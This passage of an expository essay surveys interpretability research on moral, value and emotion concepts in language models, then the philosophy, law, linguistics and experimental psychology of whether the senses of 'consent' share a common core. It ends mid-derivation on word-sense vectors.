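The OLMo models all come from one family. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covered 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half were base models, which have had only their initial training to continue text (pretraining). The other half were the same models after further training to follow instructions.

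The researchers used about 200 short scenarios for each of the five standard foundations, and another set about people who broke a social convention without doing anything immoral. This last set is a useful control because a model might represent that someone behaved oddly rather than badly. Some vectors contrasted a foundation with this control, while others contrasted it with the remaining foundations. The second kind can't reveal what the foundations have in common, for the same reason that the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 can't reveal what emotions have in common.

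To check the vectors on ordinary language, Yu and colleagues applied them to Reddit posts that people had labelled with a moral foundation. In all seven base models, every vector gave higher scores to posts about its own foundation. The differences were often small, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, even though the researchers chose the best layer for each combination of model and foundation. Authority was usually the easiest to detect and loyalty the hardest.

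Adding a foundation's vector while a model filled in a questionnaire about moral values raised the model's score for that foundation, and subtracting the vector lowered it. The effect was close to linear in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. Adding the ten most relevant sparse autoencoder features instead usually had a stronger effect. The vectors also changed answers about politics in ways that match findings on people, who tend to be more conservative if they put more weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity.

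This is fairly strong evidence that the models use these directions, at least when they answer questionnaires. It doesn't show that they apply the same concept of care to situations in a hospital and a divorce court. Questionnaire statements are openly about topics such as suffering or respect for tradition, so a vector that only made a topic more prominent could also raise the model's ratings of the statements about it.

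Yu and colleagues take the separate directions as support for the idea that morality has several dimensions rather than a single one based on harm, but this inference is weaker than it looks. A probe can separate any two kinds of text that a model represents differently, and people who judged everything by harm would still distinguish a betrayal from a desecration. Separate directions can also share a common part, as Reblitz-Richardson's results suggest these do. Five is not a natural stopping point either, because in one Llama model the dictionary had different features for physical suffering and emotional distress, both of which fall under care.

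### Value concepts across languages

If a common moral part exists, it might still be specific to English. *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is an early multilingual study of values. It covers seven concepts, including fairness, truthfulness, harmfulness and everyday morality, in 16 languages and three older model families. For each language, the researchers averaged the difference between the activations on paired positive and negative examples. They then tested whether the resulting vector could pick out the right text in new pairs, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

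The vectors worked in every language the models had learned. Even the smallest model exceeded 65% in Chichewa, which made up 0.00007% of its training text. A larger model in the same family, BLOOMZ, exceeded 81% in 10 of 12 languages. Vectors for the same concept in different languages were most similar in the middle layers. This fits both the language-independent view and the English-centred view.

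The similarities were uneven, though. In BLOOMZ, the four languages with the least training text were the least similar to the others, but two of them, Tamil and Telugu, which are related, had vectors very similar to each other. In the mostly English Llama-2, the vectors for English were rather different from those for the other languages, which resembled one another more. This doesn't fit the simplest picture of an English-centred space, in which every other language would be closest to English.

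Xu and colleagues also used a vector from one language to classify text in another. In the Llama and Qwen models, vectors from the dominant languages often worked at least as well in other languages as those languages' own vectors did. Vectors from the other languages did this less often in the dominant ones. In BLOOMZ, whose training text was more balanced, transfer worked in both directions except for the languages with very little data. This pattern could arise if the languages share a concept but the estimates of it are noisier in some of them, although Xu and colleagues found that differences in accuracy did not fully explain it. Ivanova (2026) reports in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that refusal of harmful requests also transfers between languages to varying degrees, and less reliably for some languages with little training data.

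All of Xu and colleagues' examples were machine-translated from English and kept the labels of the English originals. A sentence labelled unfair in English was also labelled unfair in Swahili, whether or not Swahili speakers would agree. The study can therefore show that an English distinction can be recovered in Swahili, but not that the model has learned the idea of fairness found in Swahili texts. Xu and colleagues deliberately left cultural differences to later work.

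### Why different verdicts do not prove different concepts

Models often judge the same dilemma differently in different languages. Care tends to have a similar influence on their judgments across languages, while the influence of other moral foundations, such as authority and fairness, varies more. These differences in verdicts can't establish that the concept of care is shared across languages and the concept of authority is not.

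Suppose a model scores the nurse's decision by adding up considerations for and against it. In both English and a second language, the care feature supports the decision with a strength of 0.8 and the authority feature opposes it with a strength of 0.6. The model multiplies care by 1 in both languages, but multiplies authority by 0.5 in English and by 1.5 in the other:

- English: 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5
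- second language: 0.8 − 1.5 × 0.6 = −0.1

If a score above zero counts as approval, the model's verdict on the nurse is approval in English and disapproval in the other language, even though the same two features are active at the same strengths in both. Deleting the authority feature would raise both scores, but by different amounts.

The languages could also differ only in where the model's cutoff falls. Something similar happened when Reblitz-Richardson applied the probes for plain sentences to the dilemma stories. The directions still ranked the moral text above its neutral partner in more than 95% of pairs for every foundation. But with the original cutoff, the probes for authority and loyalty classified the stories little better than chance. The yes-or-no answers alone would have suggested that the directions did not transfer.

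*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) notes that most tests either change the language of the question and the language of the model's reasoning together, or change only the language of the question. If a model reads a question in Hindi and also reasons in Hindi, its answer might differ from its English answer because it interpreted the question differently, or because reasoning in Hindi led it to different considerations. Varying the two languages independently would help separate these explanations, but finding out whether the concepts differ would still require measurements inside the model.

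Agreement is just as hard to interpret, because a model with two separate concepts of fairness, one for each language, would produce the same verdict in both languages on an obvious case of cheating.

### Emotion concepts in English and Korean

Comparing how concepts relate to one another gives a more detailed picture than comparing verdicts. In *Cross-Cultural Emotion Concept Representation*, Kwon, Houlihan and Phillips asked 839 English speakers and 369 Korean speakers to rate the similarity of pairs of emotions from a list of 57. The two groups' ratings correlated at 0.72, so one group's ratings account for about half of the variation in the other's (0.72² ≈ 0.52).

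In both English and Korean, the broadest division was between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, but the languages differed more in how close particular emotions were to each other. English speakers saw guilt and shame as more similar than Korean speakers did, while Korean speakers saw more similarity between happiness and regret. The emotions closest to unhappiness included despair and hopelessness in English, but anger and exasperation in Korean. An emotion word and its translation can therefore differ in which other emotions they are closest to.

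Kwon and colleagues then asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, two older models, for the same ratings in both languages:

| Model and language of the prompt | Correlation with English speakers | Correlation with Korean speakers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, Korean | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5, English | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5, Korean | 0.88 | 0.77 |

A model that repeated the English speakers' ratings would have a correlation of about 0.72 with the Korean speakers' ratings. When asked in Korean, the models reached only 0.75 or 0.77, and their answers were still much closer to the English ratings. This supports the English-centred view, because the models seem to have carried over the English relations between emotions along with the words.

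However, Kwon and colleagues chose the 57 emotions in English and then translated them, which leaves out emotions that only Korean has a word for and probably makes the two languages look more alike than they are. Random variation in people's ratings makes them look less alike, because each pair had only about 15 ratings per language. The study also measured only the models' answers, unlike the work on Claude's emotion vectors. A model could have a different arrangement of Korean emotions internally and still use the English arrangement when it has to produce a number.

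### How a general concept of harm might form

Foundations and emotions are categories that researchers chose in advance. Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku started instead from features the model already had, and it gives some idea of how a general value concept could form. Lindsey and colleagues took a feature that activates on many kinds of harmful request and averaged the strength of the connections between features to find what normally activates it.

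Many of the features that fed into the general harm features represented particular kinds of harm, such as backdoors in hacking. These specific features fired mostly on text like that used in pretraining, such as articles and web pages, and were not specific to conversations with a user. The general features typically fired in conversations where someone had asked for something harmful or inappropriate, and they activated refusal features. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features.

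Lindsey and colleagues hypothesize that a model learns about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning, the later training that turns it into an assistant, connects them to a general feature for harmful requests. The shortage of refusal features in the pretraining dictionaries only weakly supports this, because a dictionary can hardly learn a feature for refusals from text that contains almost none. Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning would be a better test.

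Yu and colleagues found that directions for moral foundations already existed in the base models. Further training changed how easy they were to detect, and the effect varied by model family. Care became much easier to detect in Llama-3.1-8B, while all five foundations became harder to detect in Qwen2.5-7B. What the foundations have in common also seems to come from pretraining. In OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine similarity between the foundations' directions was 0.06 before training, rose to 0.34 by step 5,000 and then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000. The model had not yet been trained as an assistant, so fine-tuning can't explain the similarity.

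Both accounts can be true because they concern different things. A model may learn from ordinary text that cruelty and betrayal have something in common, and later learn as an assistant that it should refuse requests for weapons or for help with fraud. Which requests it should refuse depends partly on the developer's rules. A history of a massacre describes terrible harm, but a student's request for a summary of it is not harmful.

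A general feature also doesn't require its inputs to have anything in common. Suppose a model has three perpendicular features, for weapons, fraud and harassment, each with a strength of 0 or 1. Fine-tuning could add a feature that computes

ReLU(weapons + fraud + harassment − 0.5)

The general feature would fire on all three kinds of request, although the average cosine between the original features is zero, and would amount to a list of forbidden subjects. To distinguish such a list from a real concept of harm, researchers could leave one kind of harm out of fine-tuning and then test whether the general feature fires on it. A feature based on something common to all harms should still fire, whereas a list would do so only if the new harm resembled one of the old ones.

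## Whether the senses of consent have a common core

A general feature for harm may represent something all harms have in common, or only a list of different harms. The word "consent" raises the same problem. Pozen and Levinson (2026) point out that American law uses consent to distinguish enforceable contracts from mere promises, sex from assault and a neighbourly visit from trespass, and that constitutional democracy depends on the "consent of the governed". Philosophers, lawyers and linguists disagree about what, if anything, connects these uses.

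### Five uses of the word

The table gives the usual position in American and European law, which varies between countries. The entries on personal data follow the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

| Use | Who consents to what | Information required | Can silence count? | Can they withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical treatment | A patient, to a procedure on their body | The procedure, its main risks and the alternatives | Rarely, though cooperating with a minor procedure can | Yes, unless stopping would be dangerous |
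| Sex | Each partner, to a sexual act with the other | Usually only the nature of the act and who the partner is | Laws differ, and some require a clear sign of willingness | Yes, at any moment |
| Contract | Each party, to terms that bind them | Often no general duty to inform, but no fraud | Usually not, though conduct or past dealings can | Not alone, once the contract is binding, apart from exceptions such as cooling-off periods |
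| Personal data | The person the data describe, to specified uses | At least who will use the data and why | No | Yes, at any time, for future use |
| Government | A people or its members, to the state's authority | No agreed requirement | Yes, according to theories of tacit consent | Disputed |

Medicine and sex both involve a person's body, but the information requirements for consent are very different. American doctors must tell patients about a treatment's hazards. By contrast, only seven US states treat every kind of fraud as invalidating consent to sex, according to *Commonsense Consent* (Sommers, 2020). Several others treat fraud as invalidating consent only in extreme cases, such as when a doctor touches a patient sexually under the pretence of a medical procedure.

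In tort law, which covers private wrongs such as battery and trespass, consent often doesn't require anyone to say yes. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) describes several forms of it. Actual consent is real willingness, which a restaurant guest can show by holding out their arms for someone to take their coat. Apparent consent is a reasonable but mistaken belief that a person is willing. A nurse might rely on it after taking the blood pressure of a patient who, unknown to the nurse, hates physical contact. Presumed consent covers people who would have agreed if asked, such as a child whom a stranger pushes out of the path of a car.

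Constructive consent applies even to people who object, such as a driver whom a police officer orders to wait at the scene of an accident. The law uses the word "consent" here even though it doesn't require the driver to agree. A common core that includes willingness can't cover this use, so it is probably better to treat it as a legal fiction than as a sense of the word.

Consent to government has a similar problem. John Locke argued in the 17th century that people tacitly consent to a government by living in its territory, or even travelling on its roads. David Hume replied that this is like saying a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying, when his only alternative is to jump into the sea. The consent of the governed is also collective. A majority's vote can bind a citizen who voted the other way, but the other patients on a ward could not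 vote to let a surgeon operate on someone who refuses.

### Consent as a power to change rights

Perhaps the uses are alike in what consent does. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, compares consent with promising. People create obligations for themselves by promising and rights for others by consenting, in both cases merely by deciding to. Philosophers call such an ability a normative power. Chang, in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, defines it as a capacity to create reasons by willing or say-so.

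On the usual version of this view, consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who consents. If A has a right that B not do something, B owes A a duty not to do it, and A's consent cancels that duty. The act may still be wrong for other reasons. A surgeon who operates on a willing patient does not wrong that patient, but may wrong a more urgent patient to whom they had promised the operating theatre.

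When people consent to treatment, sex or the use of their personal data, they have a right that others not do something, and they waive it for a particular act. In *Consent*, Dougherty (2021) calls this permissive consent and treats it as central to sexual and medical ethics.

Contracts fit less well because their main purpose is to create duties. Sommers notes that sex, surgery, police searches and research all involve a right against interference, whereas contract law protects people's freedom to make arrangements on terms they choose. A host who invites a friend in can usually change their mind at the door, because they still have the right to decide who enters. A seller who has signed a contract for the house can't, because they have given the buyer a claim to it. Whether people can withdraw consent therefore follows from what each kind of consent does, and isn't just a legal detail.

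Consent to government is supposed to do both things. It permits the state to tax and punish people, and it obliges them to obey.

A broader definition might cover all five uses. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent* quotes, Joseph Raz defines consent as behaviour that a person undertakes in the belief that

1. it will change another's normative situation (their rights and duties),
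2. it will do so because the person acts with that belief, and
3. observers will understand it in this way.

The behaviour can be an action or an omission, so silence can count as consent. A signature on a contract and a nod to a dentist both satisfy the definition. Locke's traveller satisfies it only if they believe that using the road changes the government's rights.

But an army officer's order seems to meet the three conditions too. The officer intends the order to give a soldier a new duty, expects it to do so because of that intention, and expects everyone to understand this. To exclude orders, we would have to add either that consent gives others permission, which brings back the problem with contracts, or that consent is a response to someone else's proposal.

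Even permission can be too broad a category. *The Scope of Consent* contrasts personal consent with the "building consent" that an official grants for a construction project. Any official in the same post could grant building consent, whereas nobody else can consent to an operation for a competent patient. Both kinds of consent make an act permissible, but only the patient's consent gives a person control over their own body.

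The narrow version is a convincing core for consent in medicine, sex and personal data. The broad version also covers contracts, and government if citizens do something in order to authorise it. It includes acts that nobody would call consent, but it can still be a common core, because a common core only has to be present in every sense. The core could therefore be as general as a deliberate change to someone's rights.

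### A state of mind, an act or both

Philosophers also disagree about what a person has to do, or think, to consent. Hurd argues that consent is a state of mind and that words and gestures are evidence of it, so a person can consent without them. But the state of mind is not enough for consent to have moral force, because it may result from youth, insanity or duress.

The main objection concerns secret consent. *Legal Theory Lexicon* (2004) gives the example of someone who says they consented to an operation but told no one. The claim sounds odd, which suggests that consent is an act of communication. But *Legal Theory Lexicon* also reports that most jurisdictions define legal consent as a state of mind.

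Hurtig, who defends the state-of-mind view, distinguishes what the word "consent" means from what consent is. The odd sentence is evidence about the word, so it could still be true that the silent patient had consented, just as whales are mammals even if speakers call them fish.

*Advance research directives* discusses a version of the communicative view in which consent is a declaration, which changes people's relations by announcing the change. Consent also affects third parties. If a homeowner lets someone carry away a television, a neighbour no longer has a reason to stop them. This supports treating consent as a public act, because the neighbour can't respond to a permission that exists only in the owner's mind. But a defender of the state-of-mind view can reply that the neighbour needs evidence of the permission, and that the permission can exist without that evidence.

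The five uses differ on whether consent is a state of mind or an act. Sex is the strongest case for a state of mind, because a frightened person may say yes without being willing. Medicine is similar, although hospitals depend on signed forms. Contract law usually relies on what a reasonable person would take the parties to mean. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm that the owner had agreed to on the back of a restaurant bill, although he insisted he had been joking. The GDPR requires a statement or a clear affirmative action, so a user who would have agreed but never clicked has not consented. In theories of tacit consent to government, behaviour can count as an act of consent even if it expresses no decision.

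One compromise is to require both a subjective decision and a social act. Hurd reports that Emily Sherwin treats consent as both, with more emphasis on the act. Requiring both covers ordinary cases in medicine, sex and data protection, but it would exclude most tacit consent to government, and also the farm sale if the owner really was joking.

The uses are more alike in what invalidates consent. Sommers describes a standard account in which consent must be knowing, competent and free, so fraud, incapacity and coercion each invalidate it. In *Forms and conditions*, Simmons (1998) adds that what a person consents to must be acceptable, since most legal systems won't enforce an agreement to become a slave.

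Freedom from coercion comes closest of these conditions to applying everywhere. A threat undermines consent to a contract, medical treatment, sex or the terms on an online form, and few people would say that a conquered population consents to its conquerors' rule. But coercion also undermines promises, gifts and resignations, so this condition too applies to a wider group of voluntary acts.

### Two senses of informed consent

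Even within medicine, "informed consent" has two senses. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguished autonomous authorisation from institutionally effective consent. A patient gives autonomous authorisation by intentionally authorising a procedure, with substantial understanding and without being substantially controlled by others. Consent is institutionally effective when a hospital or researcher has followed the rules for obtaining valid consent.

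Effective consent and autonomous authorisation can each occur without the other. A patient who signs a form without understanding it may have given effective consent but has not autonomously authorised the operation. A mature 15-year-old may fully understand an operation and authorise it, but the hospital may still need a parent's signature. Faden and Beauchamp also distinguish authorisation from compliance. A patient who goes along with a doctor's orders without thinking of the decision as their own has not authorised anything.

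The distinction helps explain why the requirements in the table differ so much. They mostly concern institutionally effective consent, and each institution has its own purposes. Contract law, for example, has to let businesses rely on signatures, so it can't investigate what every signatory understood. If there is a common core, it is more likely in the idea of authorisation than in the rules. A website visitor who accepts cookies without reading the notice, like the patient who signs without understanding, may meet the formal requirements but has hardly made a decision.

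### Alternatives to a common core

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that a word can apply to many things that have no single feature in common. His best-known example was "game". Board games resemble card games in some ways, and card games resemble ball games in others, much as some members of a family share a nose and others share a walk.

Four senses with features A to D show how this works:

- sense 1: A, B, C
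- sense 2: B, C, D
- sense 3: C, D, A
- sense 4: D, A, B

Any two senses share two of the four features, an overlap of 0.5, but no feature belongs to all four senses. So even though medical consent resembles sexual consent, and sexual consent resembles contractual consent, the senses may have no common core.

The real uses of consent partly fit this pattern. Patients, sexual partners and website users can withdraw permission. Sex and contracts usually need the agreement of both sides. Contracts and government create lasting obligations. But unlike the four senses above, most of the real uses involve voluntary acceptance of something that another person or institution will do or require. Family resemblance is most convincing for government, because theories of tacit consent can drop even voluntary acceptance.

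Everyone may instead share one concept of consent but hold different conceptions of it. John Rawls used this distinction for justice. People can agree that just institutions draw no arbitrary distinctions between persons, and still disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary. W. B. Gallie had earlier called some concepts "essentially contested", because disputes over their proper use are part of how people use them. *Common Confusions About Consent* applies a similar idea to consent in law and popular culture, identifying a generic concept and three pairs of contrasting conceptions. It attributes many mistakes to confusing one of these with another.

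This works well for disputes within a single use. Someone who thinks sexual consent requires a clear yes disagrees with someone who thinks willingness is enough. But a contract lawyer who accepts a signature on unread terms isn't disagreeing with a surgeon who insists on explaining the risks, because they have different tasks. So the five uses are mostly not rival conceptions in Rawls's sense.

The most sceptical alternative is that lawyers use several technical terms that happen to be spelled alike. The GDPR, for instance, defines consent for its own purposes, and a lawyer can apply that definition without any general theory. But the law does not always define the word. Sommers describes a 2018 sexual assault trial in Pennsylvania in which the jury asked for the legal definition of consent, and the judge replied that jurors would decide what it meant to them. In such a case, the legal outcome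 depends on the ordinary concept of consent.

### One word with several senses

Polysemous words have related senses, unlike homonyms, such as the two unrelated words spelled "bank". "Paper", for example, can mean a material, a newspaper or an academic article, and these senses are clearly connected.

One test for a common core is to use a word once in two senses. "The bank was muddy and charged high fees" sounds like a joke, because "bank" can't mean both things at once. "She consented to the operation and to the use of her records" and "He consented to the operation and to the terms of the settlement" both sound normal. This suggests that the verb has one fairly general meaning and that the rest of the sentence provides the details. The noun's meaning varies more. "The consent is in the drawer" refers to a document, and "the consent of the governed" is close to a fixed phrase.

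The two main theories of how people store words with several related senses differ on whether those senses share a core. In one, people store a thin core meaning for each word and use context to fill in the rest. In the other, they store each sense separately. "Paper" can mean a sheet of material or an organization that can fire its editor, so a core meaning that covered both would have to be very thin.

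Devorah Klein and Gregory Murphy (2001), in *The Representation of Polysemous Words*, asked people whether short phrases made sense. People responded more slowly and less accurately when a phrase used a word in a different sense from the previous phrase, as in "wrapping paper" followed by "liberal paper". The effect was similar for homonyms, which supports the view that a word's senses are represented separately.

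Other results favour a core. *Making Sense of Semantic Ambiguity* (Rodd, Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson, 2002) found that people recognise words with many related senses faster than words with few, whereas unrelated meanings slow them down. Later work by Klepousniotou and colleagues found that how hard it is to switch between senses depends on how much they overlap. So the two theories may each be right about different words. The senses of "consent" probably overlap more than the newspaper and sheet senses of "paper" do, which makes a stored core more plausible for "consent" than for "paper".

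In *Agency, desire, and the conceptual representation of consent*, Garzón, Suárez and Hannikainen (2025) studied what people understand when someone says "I consent". Using experiments with 1,232 participants and computer analysis of language, they found that people usually take the speaker to be on the receiving end of another person's act, and to accept it for the sake of something else. For example, a patient agrees to an operation in order to recover, not because they want the operation for its own sake.

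This is the most direct evidence of what the word "consent" conveys. On this evidence, medical treatment is a typical case, and data protection fits too, since people usually hand over data to get a service. Participants thought sex required more than willingness for some further purpose. Garzón and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may explain why some people doubt that consent is the right standard for sex. The description also fits contracts poorly, because both parties act.

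Related forms of the word "consent" can also suggest different relationships. In interviews for *Developing Valid and Feasible Measures of Sexual Consent for Experience Sampling Methodology*, participants felt that "consensual" included both people, whereas "consented to" reflected only one person's perspective. Some also found "consented to" too legal.

### What ordinary people count as consent

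Sommers tested whether the standard account of valid consent matches the ordinary concept. She gave American adults short stories in which a person agrees to something only because of a deliberate lie. In the first, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men, Frank falsely tells her that he is single, and she sleeps with him. Participants rated from 0 to 100 whether Ellen had consented. The average was 77, and 32% of participants gave the most common rating, 100. They still rated Frank's behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness.

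The results were similar in other domains:

| Consent to | The lie | Participants | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Frank is single | 100 | 77 |
| Ankle surgery | Insurance will cover the cost | 97 | 67 |
| Police search | The officers are looking for drugs, not guns | 58 | 82 |
| Research | The purpose of the study | 51 | 73 |
| Buying a house | The house has no termites | 48 | 73 |

When Sommers repeated these five stories with a nationally representative sample, the ratings did not differ significantly between domains. This is some evidence for a common concept. But with only about 46 people per story, moderate differences could easily have gone undetected.

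Participants weren't simply counting every yes as consent, since they rated consent lower after a threat than after a lie. Sommers compared two stories in which Ann agrees to sleep with Kevin. In one, Kevin lies about being married, and in the other he threatens to reveal Ann's embarrassing secret unless she sleeps with him. The average rating for consent was 76 after the lie and 31 after the threat, although a separate group had rated the lie and the threat about equally wrong.

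Another experiment tested whether consent obtained by a lie matters morally. A patient will agree to bunion surgery only if her insurance covers it. In one version, the surgeon truthfully tells her it doesn't, she refuses, and he operates anyway while she is under anaesthetic for another procedure. In the other, he lies and she agrees. Participants thought he deserved less punishment for the operation itself when he had lied (5.0 on a 7-point scale, compared with 6.2). They also rated her consent much higher when he had lied (42, compared with 8), but 42 is below the midpoint, so this result is less striking than the one about Frank.

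Some lies did count against consent. When a man got into a woman's bed by pretending to be her boyfriend, who was his twin brother, the average rating for her consent was only 26. This may be because his identity mattered more to her than anything else, or because the lie changed what she was agreeing to.

To separate these explanations, Sommers wrote stories in which the person cared less about the lie that changed the activity than about the other lie. In one story, a volunteer for a medical demonstration wants above all to help students learn. The professor either lies about whether the students will learn anything new, or says he will examine the volunteer's abdomen but examines the volunteer's ears instead. Participants found less consent when the professor lied about the body part, although they thought that lie mattered less to the volunteer. Stories about a tattoo and a purchase gave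 the same pattern. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) also found this pattern in language models' answers.

People therefore seem to think that consent requires knowing what one is agreeing to, but not everything that affects one's decision. It is hard to say what belongs to the activity itself without relying on judgements about consent. In a follow-up, *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, Sommers (2023) tried two linguistic tests of how people think about actions. A test based on the word "by", as in doing one thing by doing another, predicted judgements of consent, but a test based on what someone is "basically doing" did not.

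Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022) later tested for a common core more directly in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*. They described someone who says yes to surgery, sex or a police search. On a 7-point scale, average ratings for valid consent were 6.0 when the person thought the decision through, 6.4 when they were able to but didn't bother, and 4.8 when they were unable to. The ability to think it through mattered, not whether the person used it. The pattern was much the same in all three domains, although ratings were lower overall for the police search. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers suggest that people apply a single concept of valid consent across domains.

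This is the best experimental evidence for a common core, but all three domains involve permission to enter a person's body or home, the kind of consent the narrow theory covers best. The contract stories in the earlier experiments extend the evidence somewhat, but nobody asked participants about consent to government.

The pattern also may not be specific to consent. Sommers got similar results when she asked whether people had acted "voluntarily" or whether the act was "freely chosen". The common element could therefore be voluntary choice, of which consent is one example.

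Information still affects how people judge consent. In *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* (2026), missing information weakened consent without eliminating it. The study varied how much a donor knew about the research that would use her eggs. The average rating for consent rose from 4.9 out of 7 with no information to 5.8 with broad information and 6.5 with specific information.

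Averages can also hide disagreement. When the lie was about a partner's HIV infection and he passed on the virus, ratings for consent averaged 49, with a standard deviation of 42. The maximum possible standard deviation is about 50, so many people must have answered near one end of the scale or the other.

Mixed judgments about consent could mean that different people have different concepts, or that each person has one concept that applies imperfectly to hard cases. In *Self-Deception*, Isern-Mas and Hannikainen (2024) tested the same people on several cases to separate disagreement between people from conflict within one person. Their results suggested that self-deception is mainly a prototype concept, which applies more strongly to cases that resemble a typical example. The same method could show whether consent has that structure.

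If the ordinary concept differs from the philosophers' one, it isn't obvious which should be revised. *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference* uses Sommers's results as a case study and recommends asking what a concept is for. If the purpose of consent is to let people control their lives by their own values, the ordinary concept serves that purpose badly, because it allows people to count as consenting even when they are lied to about things that may matter most to them. Sommers makes a similar point, and does not claim that the law should follow public opinion.

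### German and Chinese words for consent

Comparing English with other languages is one way to check whether the uses belong together only because English has one word for them. German civil law has a general term, *Zustimmung*, and two narrower ones. Under sections 183 and 184 of the German Civil Code, *Einwilligung* is *Zustimmung* given beforehand, and *Genehmigung* is *Zustimmung* given afterwards. If a 17-year-old wants to buy a motorcycle, a parent can give an *Einwilligung* before the purchase or a *Genehmigung* after it. The parent can normally withdraw the *Einwilligung* until the purchase takes place, whereas the *Genehmigung* applies retroactively. If the seller asks the parent for a *Genehmigung* and gets no answer within two weeks, the silence counts as a refusal.

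*Einwilligung* is also the word for a patient's consent to treatment in the Civil Code and for consent in the German text of the GDPR. For contracts, the code instead uses the terms offer and acceptance (*Annahme*). German translations of "consent of the governed" commonly use *Zustimmung*. The criminal-law test for sexual assault is whether the act was against a person's recognisable will. The everyday word for consensual sex is *einvernehmlich*, which suggests a mutual understanding.

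German thus groups medicine with data protection and separates both from contracts, much as the narrow theory does. But the meanings of German terms can also vary between areas of law. For example, a building permit is called a *Baugenehmigung*, although the owner needs it before construction starts.

Chinese groups the uses differently. *Tongyi* is the word for a patient's consent in the Civil Code and for consent in the Personal Information Protection Law, which also lets people withdraw it. Article 479 of the Civil Code uses the same word when it defines acceptance in contract law as a declaration that one agrees to an offer. In everyday speech, *tongyi* can also mean sharing an opinion, as in "I agree with your view", and this kind of agreement doesn't change anyone's rights.

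German *Zustimmung* can also express agreement with an opinion, so the contrast with Chinese is smaller than it first looks. Chinese and German each have a broad word for saying yes to something, along with narrower legal terms. Chinese law also has a separate word, *zhuiren*, for approving a child's transaction afterwards.

This supports a broad core of acceptance, with permission as a narrower core for some uses. But the evidence is limited because the two languages are not independent. Modern Chinese civil law borrowed heavily from German law, and the Chinese data law resembles the GDPR in many respects. The range of a word's uses also doesn't establish how people think, since German speakers can recognise what agreeing to a contract and agreeing to an operation have in common even though their law uses different terms.

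## How to test a language model for a common core of consent

Philosophers and linguists have to infer how people store the senses of "consent" from what people say. Researchers can record and change a language model's activations, but no published study appears to have located consent inside a model. The closest evidence concerns dictionary features with "consent" in their labels, related ideas such as waiver and permission, and other words with several senses.

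### Features with "consent" in their labels

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the features of open models, lists several that seem to concern consent. One, from layer 34 of Gemma-2-27B, fires on about one token in 2,000. It makes the model more likely to write "consenting" and "consent" and, less strongly, "voluntary" and "willingly", so it may represent more than a string of letters. Two language models wrote different labels for it. One label is "consent and consensual topics", while the other describes it as a detector for the root "consens". We can't tell from either label whether the feature fires on text in which a patient tells a surgeon to go ahead.

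Other Neuronpedia entries have narrower labels. One, at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, is for consent in research ethics. Another, at layer 9 of the instruction-tuned version, is for a lack of consent or permission in relationships. Because these features come from different models and layers, they can't show whether any one model represents consent in research separately from consent in relationships, even though their labels seem to describe separate senses.

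### Waiver, deception and access rights

In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked more systematically for legal ideas close to consent. They tested three small open models for 26 fact patterns that matter in American trade-secret disputes, such as signing a nondisclosure agreement, waiving confidentiality and obtaining information by deception. A language model wrote thousands of short passages, each built around one pattern, and the researchers trained a probe for each pattern.

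The probes separated passages with a pattern from passages without it almost perfectly. In each model, the best single dictionary feature for waiver ranked a passage with a waiver above one without it about 95% of the time. But a classifier that only counted words and pairs of neighbouring words was also nearly perfect, so the models may represent waiver, or only the vocabulary people use to describe it. Zhang and Ashley suggest testing passages that change the legal facts rather than the wording, such as ones where someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures.

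In the smallest model, the feature that best indicated whether someone *could* learn a secret by taking a product apart also best indicated whether the defendant *had* done so. A consent feature might similarly fail to distinguish having the chance to agree from agreeing.

A few papers study permission in language models. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave a model the same question under different data access rights. The model's activations formed distinguishable clusters in the middle and later layers, although a flat boundary could not separate them completely. However, an access right is more like the "building consent" an official grants than a patient's agreement to surgery.

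### One vector for several senses

Older systems such as GloVe give each word one fixed vector, however many senses it has. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, worked out what that vector contains. They imagined relabelling every "tie" in the training text as tie₁ (clothing), tie₂ (a drawn match) or tie₃ (a physical act), and computing a vector for each. The vector for the ordinary word is then roughly a weighted sum:

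v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + α₃v(tie₃)

Under their mathematical model of how people produce text, the weights depend on how common the senses are. For a word with two senses that occur f₁ and f₂ times,

α₁ = f₁ / (f₁ + f₂) and α₂ = f₂ / (f₁ + f₂)

To test the formula, the researchers merged random pairs of words into artificial ones, so they already knew the vector for each "sense". The GloVe vectors for the artificial words had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the vectors the formula predicted when 1,000 pairs were merged, and 0.77 with 30,000 pairs.

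The formula is no help in finding a common core. Suppose sense i of "consent" has the vector c + pᵢ, where c is common to all the senses and pᵢ is private. The weights add up to 1, so the word's vector is

c + α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + α₃p₃ + …

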